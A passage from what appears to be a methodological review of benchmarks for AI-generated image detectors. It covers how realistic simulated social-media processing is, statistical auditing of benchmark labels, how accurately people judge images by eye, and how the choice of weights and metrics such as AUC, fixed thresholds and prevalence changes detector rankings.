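On RRDataset, by contrast, the 17 detectors' average false-positive rate fell from 15.3% to 11.5% after real sharing. The false alarms in REALIS may therefore come partly from transformations that are rare in ordinary sharing. But MISLNet's result on Facebook shows that a real platform can also cause many false alarms.

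### Do random chains resemble real sharing?

The clearest difference is in JPEG quality. The ReWIND dataset, from *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), contains 9,646 circulating copies of 162 viral pictures. The table compares these copies and the platform settings from TrueFake with the JPEG transformation in REALIS.

| Source | JPEG quality |
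|---|---|
| X | 87 |
| Telegram | 85 |
| Facebook | 61 to 92, depending on the image |
| Circulating copies in ReWIND | mostly 70 to 95 |
| REALIS, level 1 to level 5 | 45 to 7 |

Even the weakest JPEG setting in REALIS is harsher than any compression Dell'Anna and colleagues measured on the three platforms. Its separate repeated-compression transformation is harsher still, because even the weakest level re-saves the image more than once at a quality of 45 or lower. This probably explains why the REALIS team found repeated compression damaging at every level.

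The steps also occur in unrealistic proportions. Platforms compress most uploads, but only three of the ten groups involve compression, so a random draw leaves about a third of the images with no compression apart from the final, nearly lossless save. About 30% of the images in REALIS receive added noise, which sharing doesn't normally add. Some of the most damaging transformations, such as a blur that imitates textured glass, have no obvious counterpart on a social network.

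An unrealistic simulation can still be useful, because a detector that withstands unexpected transformations may also keep working when a platform changes its software. REALIS can show which transformations each detector is vulnerable to, but its AUC of 0.550 doesn't estimate how well a detector would perform on pictures from Facebook.

Tests on real platforms have a milder version of the same problem. Each step in RRDataset is real, but the researchers chose how many rounds of sharing each image went through. They put 90% of the images through at least three, and nobody knows whether pictures that reach a fact-checker have typically been through one or five. TrueFake tests a single upload. People often share pictures as screenshots, but RRDataset, TrueFake and REALIS all leave these out. WildAIGC-Bench contains some.

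People may also process an image deliberately to remove traces of generation. A benchmark should score this separately because how often and how heavily people do it is unrelated to ordinary sharing.

### When no evidence is left

Severe processing could in principle turn a photograph and a fake into the same pixels, so that no detector could tell them apart. A low score doesn't show that this has happened, because the detector may have failed to use evidence that remained.

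Several results suggest that useful evidence often survives sharing. The NTIRE winners reached an AUC of 0.972 on heavily distorted images, higher than UniFD's score on REALIS. The difference may reflect larger models, better preparation or easier fakes, and running the winning systems on REALIS-Expert would help separate these explanations.

Detectors also improved on shared images without training on shared copies. The supplement to *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* shows that training AIDE, one of the 17 detectors, on unshared RRDataset images raised its recall on shared fakes from 13.4% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 18.1% to 21.3%. The test may have included shared copies of the training images, but those would make up only about an eighth of it. A more serious concern is that AIDE may have learned how RRDataset's photographs differ from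 its fakes in subject or style, since sharing doesn't remove those differences.

When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to disregard damage from sharing and re-digitization, and gave it worked examples, its accuracy on re-digitized images rose from 73.1% to 78.6%. The images were the same, so part of the original loss of accuracy came from how the model interpreted the damage.

Builders could test whether a level of damage is too severe by training detectors of several different designs on images with exactly that damage, gradually increasing the number of training images. If scores keep rising, the images still contain evidence that detectors can learn to use. If every design stays near an AUC of 0.5, builders can't use that level to compare how well detectors find fakes. They can still use it to check whether a detector raises false alarms on badly damaged photographs instead of returning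 an uncertain score.

### Calibrating a simulation with paired copies

Builders can make a simulation more realistic by comparing original files with the copies that a platform returns:

1. Choose photographs and fakes in the range of sizes and formats that people upload.
2. Upload them, download the copies, and record each copy's size, format and compression settings.
3. Adjust the simulation until it reproduces those changes, and apply it to a second set of originals that have also gone through the platform.
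4. Run several detectors on the real and simulated copies, and compare the verdicts image by image.

The last step matters because two copies can have the same size and JPEG quality but differ in sharpening or resizing method. This step doesn't need many images. If a detector's verdicts on the real and simulated copies differ for 10% of 500 fakes, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Builders would need a similar number of photographs to check the false-positive rate. TrueFake already has the necessary pairs for three platforms.

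A similar method has worked for video. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) estimated how platforms resize and compress videos from fewer than 50 uploads per resolution. They then imitated that processing on other videos and retrained detectors on them. On videos shared on Facebook, these detectors improved about as much as detectors retrained on real shared copies. On YouTube, they improved less for one type of face manipulation. Results were also less consistent in newer tests, where upload limits left the team with fewer examples.

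Re-photographed images need more varied pairs. The moiré pattern depends on the camera's pixel density, the lens and the arrangement of dots on the screen, according to *UniDemoiré* (2025). Builders would therefore have to combine several phones with several screens. *Through the Lens* (2025) collects such pairs by using smartphones to photograph deepfakes displayed on a monitor.

Pairs from a platform show what one upload does, but not how many uploads a typical picture has gone through. Guillaro and colleagues used ReWIND to make a more realistic guess. They found that roughly half of the circulating copies had been cropped, and they matched their simulation, AncesTree, to the crops and compression they observed. AncesTree simulates up to five successive reposts, each with a 50% chance of cropping, a 60% chance of resizing and a 95% chance of compression. The scores of photographs and fakes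 overlapped more with each repost for all four detectors they plotted.

Five reposts is still an assumption, because a JPEG's settings describe only its most recent save. ReWIND also includes only pictures with at least ten copies online, and those may have longer histories than a picture a witness sends straight to a newsroom. Newsrooms could supply better data by recording the size, format and compression of every submission, and whether it is a screenshot. They could also ask people who submit their own photographs for the original files. Pairing each original with the copy that first arrived would show the effects of real sharing, and neither researchers' uploads nor copies found online can provide such pairs.

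## What human auditing can and cannot verify

Sharing an image changes its pixels but not its label, so a photograph reposted five times is still authentic, although someone who sees only the last copy may not be able to tell. Benchmark builders ask people to check labels, remove bad images and test how convincing the fakes are, and each task requires different information.

Checking a label requires evidence of the image's origin, such as a generator's log, the original photograph or a statement from the maker. Reviewers can find flawed images by looking at the pictures, and discard, for example, a corrupt file or an "edit" that was meant to remove a parked vehicle but left it there. A test of how hard the images are for people should show participants the pictures without the evidence of origin, and the builder must already know the right answers. If a reviewer confirms the label "authentic"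 only because nothing in the picture looks odd, that judgment helps measure difficulty but doesn't verify the label.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. The operator, Network Rail, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). Network Rail needed evidence from outside the picture because studying the image more closely could not have shown that the bridge was safe.

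### Auditing a sample from each class

Nobody can carefully check the evidence for 100,000 images, so builders have to audit a sample. In a stratified audit, they divide the benchmark into strata, such as classes or generators, and draw a random sample from each. Let W be a stratum's share of the benchmark, n the number of its images that reviewers check, and p the share of those with wrong labels. Then, adding over all strata:

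- Estimated error rate = sum of W × p
- Variance of the estimate = sum of W² × p × (1 − p) / (n − 1)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The formula omits a correction for sampling from a finite collection, which hardly matters if reviewers check only a few per cent of each stratum.

Suppose a benchmark has 100,000 images, and reviewers check 300 from each class.

| Class | Share of benchmark | Wrong labels in 300 | Error rate | 95% interval |
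|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 50% | 3 | 1% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Fully synthetic | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Locally tampered | 10% | 24 | 8% | 5.4–11.6% |

The estimated error rate for the whole benchmark is 0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 0% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.3%. Dividing the 27 errors by the 900 checks would give 3%, which is too high because tampered images make up a third of the audit but only a tenth of the benchmark.

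The overall label error rate is 1.3%, but the rate among tampered images, the smallest class, is 8%. The audit implies about 1,300 wrong labels in total, about 800 of them in that class. If those 800 images are unaltered photographs, they lower a good detector's measured recall. AI images mislabeled as photographs raise its measured false-positive rate.

A detector that catches 90% of real edits and wrongly flags 2% of photographs would have a measured recall of 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 2%, or 83%. One that catches 60% would score 55%. The two detectors would still rank in the right order, but both scores would be too low.

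### What zero errors can show

The 3/n limit for a detector that makes no false alarms also applies to an audit that finds no wrong labels. Finding no errors among the 300 synthetic images rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of the labels in that class were wrong, an audit of this size would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Ruling out rates above 0.5% would take about 600 checks without an error.

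The table's upper limit for this class is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because its intervals allow for error in both directions. They use the Wilson formula:

- Interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. According to its documentation, *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, uses this formula because, unlike the usual margin of error, it stays between 0% and 100% and remains informative near either end.

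The combined estimate has a similar problem. Its standard error of 0.33 points suggests a range of about 0.7% to 1.9%, but the calculation assigns no variance to the synthetic class, as if the audit had proved all 40,000 of its labels correct. A 1% error rate in that class would raise the overall rate by 0.4 points.

A more cautious range comes from the method that Epoch AI uses for weighted survey answers. It gives each response a weight w and replaces n in the Wilson formula with an effective sample size:

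- Effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Each authentic image that reviewers checked in the audit represents about 167 images in the benchmark, each synthetic image about 133, and each tampered image about 33. Because these weights are unequal, the 900 checks are only as precise as 714 equally weighted ones, and the range becomes 0.7% to 2.4%.

### Where to check more images

A simple random sample of 900 images from the whole benchmark would contain about 90 tampered images. If 8% of those were mislabeled, reviewers would find about seven wrong labels, and the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 4% to 15%. A generator that made 1% of the benchmark would contribute about nine images to the sample, too few to reveal anything but a very large failure.

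Equal samples are a sensible choice if users will look at each class separately. If the aim is to estimate only the overall error rate, builders can get the smallest standard error by giving each stratum this share of the checks:

- Share of checks = W × √( p(1 − p) ) / sum of the same product over all strata

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It requires a guess at each class's error rate, usually from a small pilot audit. If the guesses were 1% for authentic images, 0.5% for synthetic and 8% for tampered, the 900 checks would divide into 426, 242 and 232. Tampered images would get about a quarter of the checks, though they are only a tenth of the benchmark, because their labels are the least certain.

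Doubt about where photographs came from is a reason to check more of them. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs come from stock sites, where the uploader's word is the only evidence that they are authentic. Suppose also that 10% of these are AI images and that all the other photographs are authentic. A random sample of 300 from all 50,000 would contain about 30 stock pictures and three errors, too few to show where the problem lies. If the builders treated the stock pictures as a separate stratum and checked 300 of them, they would find about 30 errors and could replace that source.

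Reviewers could also start with images on which a detector disagrees with the label. This finds errors quickly, but the share of errors among those images is not the benchmark's error rate. To estimate that rate, the builders would have to treat the disagreements as one stratum, sample the remaining images too, and weight the results. Correcting only the disagreements would also favour that detector, since the wrong labels it agrees with would stay in the benchmark.

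Correcting the 24 errors found in the audit would still leave about 776 in the tampered class, so the builders need to find the cause. If, for example, one editing model often returned the photograph unchanged, they can recheck all of that model's images and then audit a fresh sample.

### How well people judge images by eye

An audit can estimate label errors only if the reviewers can recognise them. This can be easy for a tampered image when the reviewer sees the original beside the edit and can check whether, for example, a vehicle has been removed. Without an original or other evidence, the reviewer has to judge the picture by eye, and people are getting worse at this as generators improve. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports Epoch AI results showing that US adults identified AI images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but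 those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

Recall alone can't show whether people or detectors perform close to chance, because it doesn't measure how often they flag real photographs. Das calls people's 54% recall close to chance, but people who flag 54% of fakes and only 20% of real photographs can tell the two apart to some extent.

In the perception study for OpenFake, Livernoche and colleagues showed each of 100 participants 12 photographs and 12 fakes, two from each of six generators. They made the fakes from descriptions of the photographs, and no participant saw the same description illustrated twice. Participants identified as fake 87.9% of the images from the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 81.1% of those from xAI's Grok 2. The rates were between 68% and 71% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, and 49.0% for Google's Imagen 3.

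The paper equates that last result with random guessing. But the same people flagged only 28.2% of the real photographs as AI-generated, so they did somewhat better than guessing on Imagen 3, with a balanced accuracy of 60.4%. The figures for single generators are also uncertain because the whole survey used 168 images, or only 24 per generator if the team divided them evenly.

Even so, judging by eye this accurately would make an audit unreliable. Suppose 300 images labelled authentic include three generated by Imagen 3. Reviewers as accurate as these participants would catch one or two of the three and wrongly reject about 84 genuine photographs. They would estimate a labelling error rate of about 28%, when the true rate is 1%.

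### When the image has been shared or re-photographed

RRDataset's human study tested people on damaged copies as well as originals. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 192 participants to judge either everyday pictures or pictures of news subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Each person worked alone in a quiet room with a 4K display, no internet access and no time limit. They first judged 120 images, with 20 photographs and 20 fakes in each of three conditions: original, shared and re-digitized. After seeing a few labelled examples, they judged another 120 in the same format. The table gives the results of the first test.

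| Condition | Everyday: fakes flagged | Everyday: photographs flagged | News: fakes flagged | News: photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 18.4% | 46.2% | 15.8% |
| Shared | 46.9% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| Re-digitized | 42.0% | 16.5% | 29.2% | 34.9% |

People flagged fakes barely more often than real photographs when they judged shared news pictures, and less often than real photographs when the pictures had been re-digitized. Their verdicts on such images would be useless as labels, and these are the subjects that matter most to a newsroom.

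People gave different reasons for calling an image AI-made depending on how it had been degraded. Texture, edges and clarity made up 25.8% of the reasons for original images and 52.4% for shared ones. The share for lighting, reflections and overall hue rose from 24.1% to 42.3% with re-digitization. This suggests that people mistook some of the damage for traces of generation, so reviewers should see the least processed copy that exists.

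The share of fakes that people flagged rose from 42.1% in the first test to 55.9% in the second, averaged over both groups and all conditions. The share of photographs they accepted also rose, from 77.5% to 81.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to learning from the examples. Practice may explain some of the gains, because nobody took the second test without seeing the examples.

Participants' accounts of how they handle doubtful images were misleading. In the news group, 89.3% said that they lean towards "AI-generated" when they can't decide, yet over both tests this group called only about 30% of the images AI-generated, although half were. Participants also became less sure as the damage increased, feeling somewhat or very certain about 51.8% of the original images but only 22.7% of the re-digitized ones. An audit should therefore offer reviewers an "undecided" option instead of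 assuming which way they will lean when in doubt.

### Whether experts do better

Professional experience alone does not seem to make people reliable auditors. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US intelligence analysts, about two thirds of whom had some experience of digital forensics. With unlimited time and the ability to zoom in, the analysts judged 72% of the images correctly. The paper also cites earlier research in which experience with forensics or face recognition gave people no reliable advantage.

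The analysts then had 30 minutes of training on five kinds of flaw:

- impossible anatomy, such as malformed hands or teeth
- stylistic signs, such as plastic-looking skin
- objects that could not work, or garbled writing
- shadows, reflections or perspective that break the laws of physics
- scenes that do not fit the culture or period

Half the analysts judged one set of images before the training and another set afterwards, and the other half saw the sets in reverse order, so an easier second set would not look like an effect of training. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, although the interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7. In several earlier studies, training had made people catch more fakes but also distrust more photographs.

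The design can't separate the effect of training from that of practice, because no group took both tests untrained. The fakes came from the versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly available for a study in 2024, so analysts might do worse on current images. Even after training, they were wrong about one image in five. The improvement may be worthwhile for someone who has to judge images quickly, but a benchmark needs far more accurate labels.

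Expert annotation is more useful when the expert has evidence beyond the picture itself. A forensic examiner can study the file's structure, find earlier copies and compare the scene with other views of the same place. The experts who assessed the real cases in the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark sometimes concluded only that an image was likely to be authentic. A benchmark should record that uncertainty, because changing "likely authentic" to "authentic" hides the chance that the expert is wrong.

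### Keeping only the fakes that fool people

Some builders use human judgement to choose the images rather than to check them. Yan and colleagues, for example, kept a fake in Chameleon only if two people took it for a photograph. This removes easy images but changes the population the benchmark represents.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 fakes. Half have visible flaws and fool a person 20% of the time, and the other half have none and fool a person 80% of the time. If the builder keeps only the fakes that fool two reviewers judging independently, about 20 with visible flaws and 320 without them remain. The share with visible flaws falls from 50% to 6%.

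A detector that catches 90% of the flawed fakes and 50% of the others has a recall of 70% on the original collection and 52% on the images that remain after filtering. A second detector relies on invisible traces and catches 60% of both kinds, so its recall is 60% either way. The first detector is therefore better on the full collection but worse on the filtered one. Both rankings are correct, but a builder who publishes only the filtered result has to say that it applies to fakes that fool people.

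Keeping only the images that fool people can also change a benchmark's mix of subjects. Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report that participants did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes and city scenes. A benchmark limited to the images that fooled them would therefore have relatively fewer portraits and more landscapes.

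How the fakes are selected also affects what a human study appears to show. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran each prompt through Midjourney 7 several times and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 images, people were right 54% of the time. As Pavão acknowledges, that figure measures how well people do on selected fakes. They would probably do better on a random sample of Midjourney's output. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, a much larger experiment with 50,444 participants, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) also found that human curation of the fakes significantly affects how accurately people judge them.

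In Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the median score was 60%. The organiser had excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands to make the contest fair, and noted that the test therefore didn't represent a world in which many AI images have such errors.

Pavão defends selection by arguing that people who share AI portraits usually pick their most realistic results, so a curated set resembles what circulates. That may be true of people who want to deceive, but others post clumsy fakes. A researcher choosing among several outputs is also only guessing which one a forger would choose.

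A builder who wants a hard test can keep all the fakes and record how many people recognised each one. Users could then compare a detector's recall on the fakes that fool most people with its recall on the rest. This takes many judgements per image. Pavão's images received about 39 each, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, which is too wide to be luck alone, but some of the images with the lowest accuracy would look easier in a second test.

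The records would also need a date, because a fake that fooled most people in 2024 may not fool them now. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) argues that people may learn new cues as they see more AI images, so difficulty depends on the viewers as well as the generator.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

Builders often ask two people to review each label and report how often they agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when errors are rare, because both reviewers will approve most images. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

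- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers check the same 300 tampered images. Each marks 24 labels as wrong, but only 12 of those labels are the same. They agree on those 12 and on the 264 that neither marks, so observed agreement is 92%. Two people who each marked 8% at random would agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85.3%. Kappa is therefore only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

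The overlap can also give a rough estimate of the errors that both reviewers missed. If every mark is correct and the reviewers worked independently, the first found half of the errors that the second found. The first reviewer's 24 errors are then about half of the total:

- Estimated total errors = 24 × 24 / 12 = 48

The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, so about 12 would remain. The true number would be lower if some marks were mistakes, and higher if both reviewers tended to miss the same subtle errors. A third person who examines the 24 disagreements with all the evidence can correct the mistaken marks but cannot find the errors both reviewers missed.

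High agreement between reviewers does not prove that the labels are right. Chameleon, for example, includes a fake only if both of its reviewers mistook it for a photograph, so they agreed on the wrong label for all 11,170 fakes.

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers helps when each is right more often than not, but it can make the result worse when each is usually wrong. In RRDataset's first test, people recognised 23.3% of the shared fakes on news subjects. If five such people judged each fake independently and the majority decided, they would catch only about 9%.

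Evidence-based review is the better way to establish a label, but it can fail too. A fact-check often shows a fake beside the genuine photograph, so someone who copies the wrong picture from the page will mislabel it. Yu and colleagues had reviewers match the evidence to the particular image partly for this reason. Two reviewers who read the same mistaken fact-check will still agree, so at least one should look for a second source.

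### What a published audit should report

A reader should be able to recalculate the error rate from the published audit and see which images it covers. The builders therefore need to publish:

1. The version of the benchmark, the strata and the number of images in each.
2. How they drew the sample, and how many images they checked in each stratum.
3. What evidence the reviewers saw, and what counted as an error.
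4. The number of wrong and undecided labels in each stratum, with intervals, followed by the weighted total.
5. A table of both reviewers' verdicts before they discussed them.
6. What the builders corrected, and the result of any fresh audit.

Undecided labels can matter more than confirmed errors. If reviewers find three wrong labels among 300 photographs and can't decide on another 30, the error rate in the sample is between 1% and 11%. Reporting 1% would treat every undecided photograph as authentic.

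Dropping images that reviewers can't classify can make a test easier by removing convincing fakes, and dropping disputed photographs can hide false alarms. Livernoche and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their Canadian election set. They accepted a photograph as real if it had support such as a credit from a reputable source, other pictures of the same event or camera metadata, and they could discard images without such support. They kept 1,220 of roughly 2,000 candidates, though many of the rest were irrelevant, such as screenshots of text.

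The detector caught 141 of the 163 fakes that remained after some images were discarded, a recall of 86.5%. If the discarded images included 40 fakes that it would have missed, its recall on all the fakes would be 69%. Benchmark builders can keep discarded images in a separate file, outside the main score, and label them later if an original photograph or a statement from the image's maker turns up.

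## How scores are weighted, compared and read

Two benchmarks can rank the same detectors differently even if both have accurate labels. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 23 pretrained versions of 16 detectors on 12 datasets, with a total of 2.6 million images from 291 generators. They ran each detector on a sample from each dataset, without retraining it, and counted an image as flagged if its score exceeded 0.5. The detectors' mean accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 75.0%, and no detector came first on every dataset.

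### Why rankings change between datasets

To measure how closely two datasets agree, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

- ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of detectors, and d is the difference between a detector's ranks on the two datasets. Suppose there are five detectors. If the first and second swap places, and so do the fourth and fifth, the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. If only the first and last swap, the sum is 32 and ρ is −0.6.

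Across pairs of datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. Detector rankings were therefore moderately similar for a typical pair and almost unrelated for the least similar pair. Most detectors moved more than ten places between datasets. Rankings of video detectors may be just as unstable. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 between an existing dataset and its own benchmark, though for only six detectors.

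Ren and colleagues think the main cause is how well a detector's training data matches the generators in the test. They compared versions of AIDE that differ only in their training images. All scored at least 98% on GenImage, but on the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark, the version trained on GenImage scored 53.5% and the one trained on ProGAN scored 4.7%. Community-Forensics, the detector with the steadiest ranking, was trained on images from a wide range of generators.

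The scoring may have added to the instability. Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced between photographs and fakes, but they report an accuracy of 0.2% for UniFD on the Community Forensics test set. To score that low on a balanced sample, UniFD would have had to flag almost every photograph and accept almost every fake. The sample much more likely contained almost nothing but fakes, in which case the reported accuracy was really recall, and a detector that flagged every image would rank first.

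Ranking the detectors again by balanced accuracy, on datasets with both classes, would show how much of the instability remains. Some of it probably would, because the rank correlations between WildAIGC-Bench and older benchmarks range from 0.20 to 0.75 even though they all use balanced accuracy.

### How weights can decide the winner

Any overall score is a weighted average, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. If s is the share of images that a detector classifies correctly in a stratum, and w is that stratum's weight, then:

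- Overall score = sum of w × s, where the weights add up to 1

The table shows two hypothetical detectors under two sets of weights. The first set weights the three classes equally. The second gives authentic images 90% of the weight, fully synthetic images 9% and tampered images 1%.

| Detector | Authentic | Fully synthetic | Locally tampered | Equal weights | Weights of 90, 9 and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
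| A | 98% | 80% | 20% | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| B | 90% | 75% | 60% | 75.0% | 88.4% |

B leads by 9 points with equal weights, and A leads by 7 with the other weights. A leads whenever tampered images have less than 11% of the total weight, and B leads whenever they have more than 17%, no matter how the rest is divided.

Realistic proportions alone don't make a score good. With weights of 90, 9 and 1%, a program that labelled every image real would score 90%, which is higher than B's score. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In 10,000 images with that mix, A would raise 180 false alarms and miss 180 synthetic and 80 tampered images. B would raise 900 false alarms and miss 225 synthetic and 40 tampered images. If a missed synthetic image and a false alarm do equal harm, B is better only if a missed tampered image does more than about 19 times as much. An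 insurer that pays out on edited photographs might consider a missed tampered image that harmful, but a platform that deletes whatever the detector flags probably would not.

Weights can also change the ranking of real detectors. In Yu and colleagues' main results, where every image counts equally within its class, the forensic model UniGenDet leads B-Free by 67.7% to 66.6%. When they give every source page the same weight, B-Free leads by 65.1% to 64.4%.

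A benchmark's builders should publish the result for each stratum, because they can't know every user's mix of images or how much each kind of error matters to them, and users can't recover the separate results from an average. With the separate results, a newsroom can apply its own weights, and a court that worries about the worst case can look up the lowest figure, 20% for A and 60% for B.

ROC AUC can also be reweighted, at least across generators. Gushchin and colleagues calculate it separately for each generator against one shared pool of photographs, then take a simple average so that generators with more images don't dominate. Because the photographs are shared, a user can instead weight the average by how often each generator turns up, which gives exactly the AUC for that mix of generators. If each generator came with its own photographs, the average would leave out comparisons between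 one generator's fakes and another's photographs.

### ROC AUC, a threshold of 0.5, or a fixed false-positive rate

Gushchin and colleagues use ROC AUC as their main measure because it doesn't require choosing a threshold for each detector. The best reason to avoid thresholds is that they are the easiest part of a detector to change. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) improved existing detectors by shifting all their scores by a single number estimated from a small sample of the target images.

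Their analysis gives two reasons why 0.5 is often the wrong threshold. One is that the share of fakes in use may differ from the share in training. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of photographs and fakes, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. If a share π of the images in use are fake, the threshold that minimises errors is 1 − π. When one image in a hundred is fake, the detector should flag only images that score above 0.99.

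The other reason is that fakes from unfamiliar generators tend to score lower, which calls for a lower threshold. Correcting for this with a single number assumes that all the fakes' scores have shifted by about the same amount, which may not be true when the fakes come from a mixture of old and new generators.

Ren and colleagues defend the fixed threshold of 0.5 on the grounds that moderators and investigators usually install a released model as it is, because they have no labelled images to adjust it with. For these users, a badly placed threshold is a fault in the product. Across all of Ren and colleagues' experiments, accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.82, but some detectors with an AUC above 0.8 on a dataset had an accuracy below 50% on that dataset.

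*VendorBench-100* (2026) found the same problem in commercial services and general models. Hive, TruthScan, DRCT and Claude Opus 4.8 all had an AUC above 0.79. But at the threshold of 0.5, their Matthews correlation coefficients were between 0.23 and 0.32, on a measure where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A score of 0.5 has no common meaning across detectors. Researchers can instead set each detector's threshold in advance on separate images. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose one threshold for their detector, SaySee, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and applied it unchanged to 24 test sets. SaySee's mean AUC was 0.982 and its mean balanced accuracy was 93.7%. Reporting both shows how well the detector ranks generated images against real ones and how well its threshold transfers to new test sets.

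Recall at a fixed false-positive rate suits users who can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. AUC averages recall over every false-positive rate, including rates above 50% that no newsroom would accept. On the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* had an AUC of 0.915 but caught only 58% of the fakes when it could wrongly flag no more than 1% of real photographs. Yang and colleagues set a 5% false-positive limit in SYNCRED-Bench for this reason.

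The choice of measure affects the ranking on WildAIGC-Bench. The table shows five of the visual detectors, all with a threshold of 0.5. PE-518 is one of Yu and colleagues' own detectors.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.75 | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| OmniAID | 0.72 | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Dual Data Alignment | 0.69 | 64.6% | 37.7% | 8.5% |
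| DRCT | 0.66 | 57.8% | 29.7% | 14.1% |
| PE-518 | 0.57 | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |

PE-518 has by far the lowest AUC, but its balanced accuracy is higher than DRCT's, and it is the only one of the five with a false-positive rate below 2%. Its AUC is low because it does worse than chance at ranking the images it does not flag, which someone who acts only on its flags would not notice.

The same figures show why AUC can be unfair to models that give only a verdict. If every image scores either 0 or 1, AUC equals balanced accuracy. Gemini's AUC would be 0.79 on its verdicts alone, and might be higher if it gave graded scores. Keeping only PE-518's verdicts, however, would raise its AUC from 0.57 to 0.61.

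For detectors that return scores, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the most useful headline figure, but it depends on how the threshold is set. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) examined a detector of AI-generated chest X-rays. After JPEG compression at quality 75, resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to 6.5% but cut recall from 98.7% to 48.6%. The AUC had fallen from 0.987 to 0.841, so compression had made the detector worse at ranking generated images above real ones, as well as shifting its scores. Recall at the old threshold alone would not have shown this.

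Builders also need enough photographs to set a strict limit on false positives. With 638 photographs, a 1% limit allows about six false positives, and a threshold that flags six photographs could have a true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.0%.

### What a flag means when fakes are rare

A fact-checker looking at a flagged image needs to know the chance that it is a fake. That depends on recall and the false-positive rate, but also on prevalence, the share of fakes among all the images checked. Jia and colleagues give the formula, where π is the prevalence:

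- Share of flags that are right = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The table applies it to Gemini's results on WildAIGC-Bench, a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1.57%.

| Share of images that are fake | Correct flags per 10,000 images | False alarms per 10,000 images | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 78 | 97% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 118 | 93% |
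| 1% | 60 | 155 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 157 | 4% |

The detector is the same in every row. A fact-checking desk that receives mostly suspicious pictures could take its flags seriously, but if a platform scanned every upload, most of the uploads it flagged would be real photographs.

A verdict of "real", unlike one of "fake", becomes more reliable as fakes become rarer. When half the images are fake, 29% of those Gemini accepts as real are fake, so its acceptance is weak evidence. When one in a hundred is fake, 0.4% of those it accepts are fake, but a user who accepted every image without checking would be wrong only 1% of the time.

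Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives a number that doesn't depend on prevalence. For Gemini it is about 38, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by about 38. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they become 38 to 99, which is a probability of 28%. The number is about 12 for B-Free and 1.3 for FakeVLM, so a flag from FakeVLM barely changes the odds.

Prevalence can also reverse the choice between two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of several detectors with a version of AIDE trained on ProGAN. The paper calculates that if one image in a hundred were fake, 56.5% of AIDE's flags would be correct, compared with 12.8% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble caught only about 6% more fakes than AIDE.

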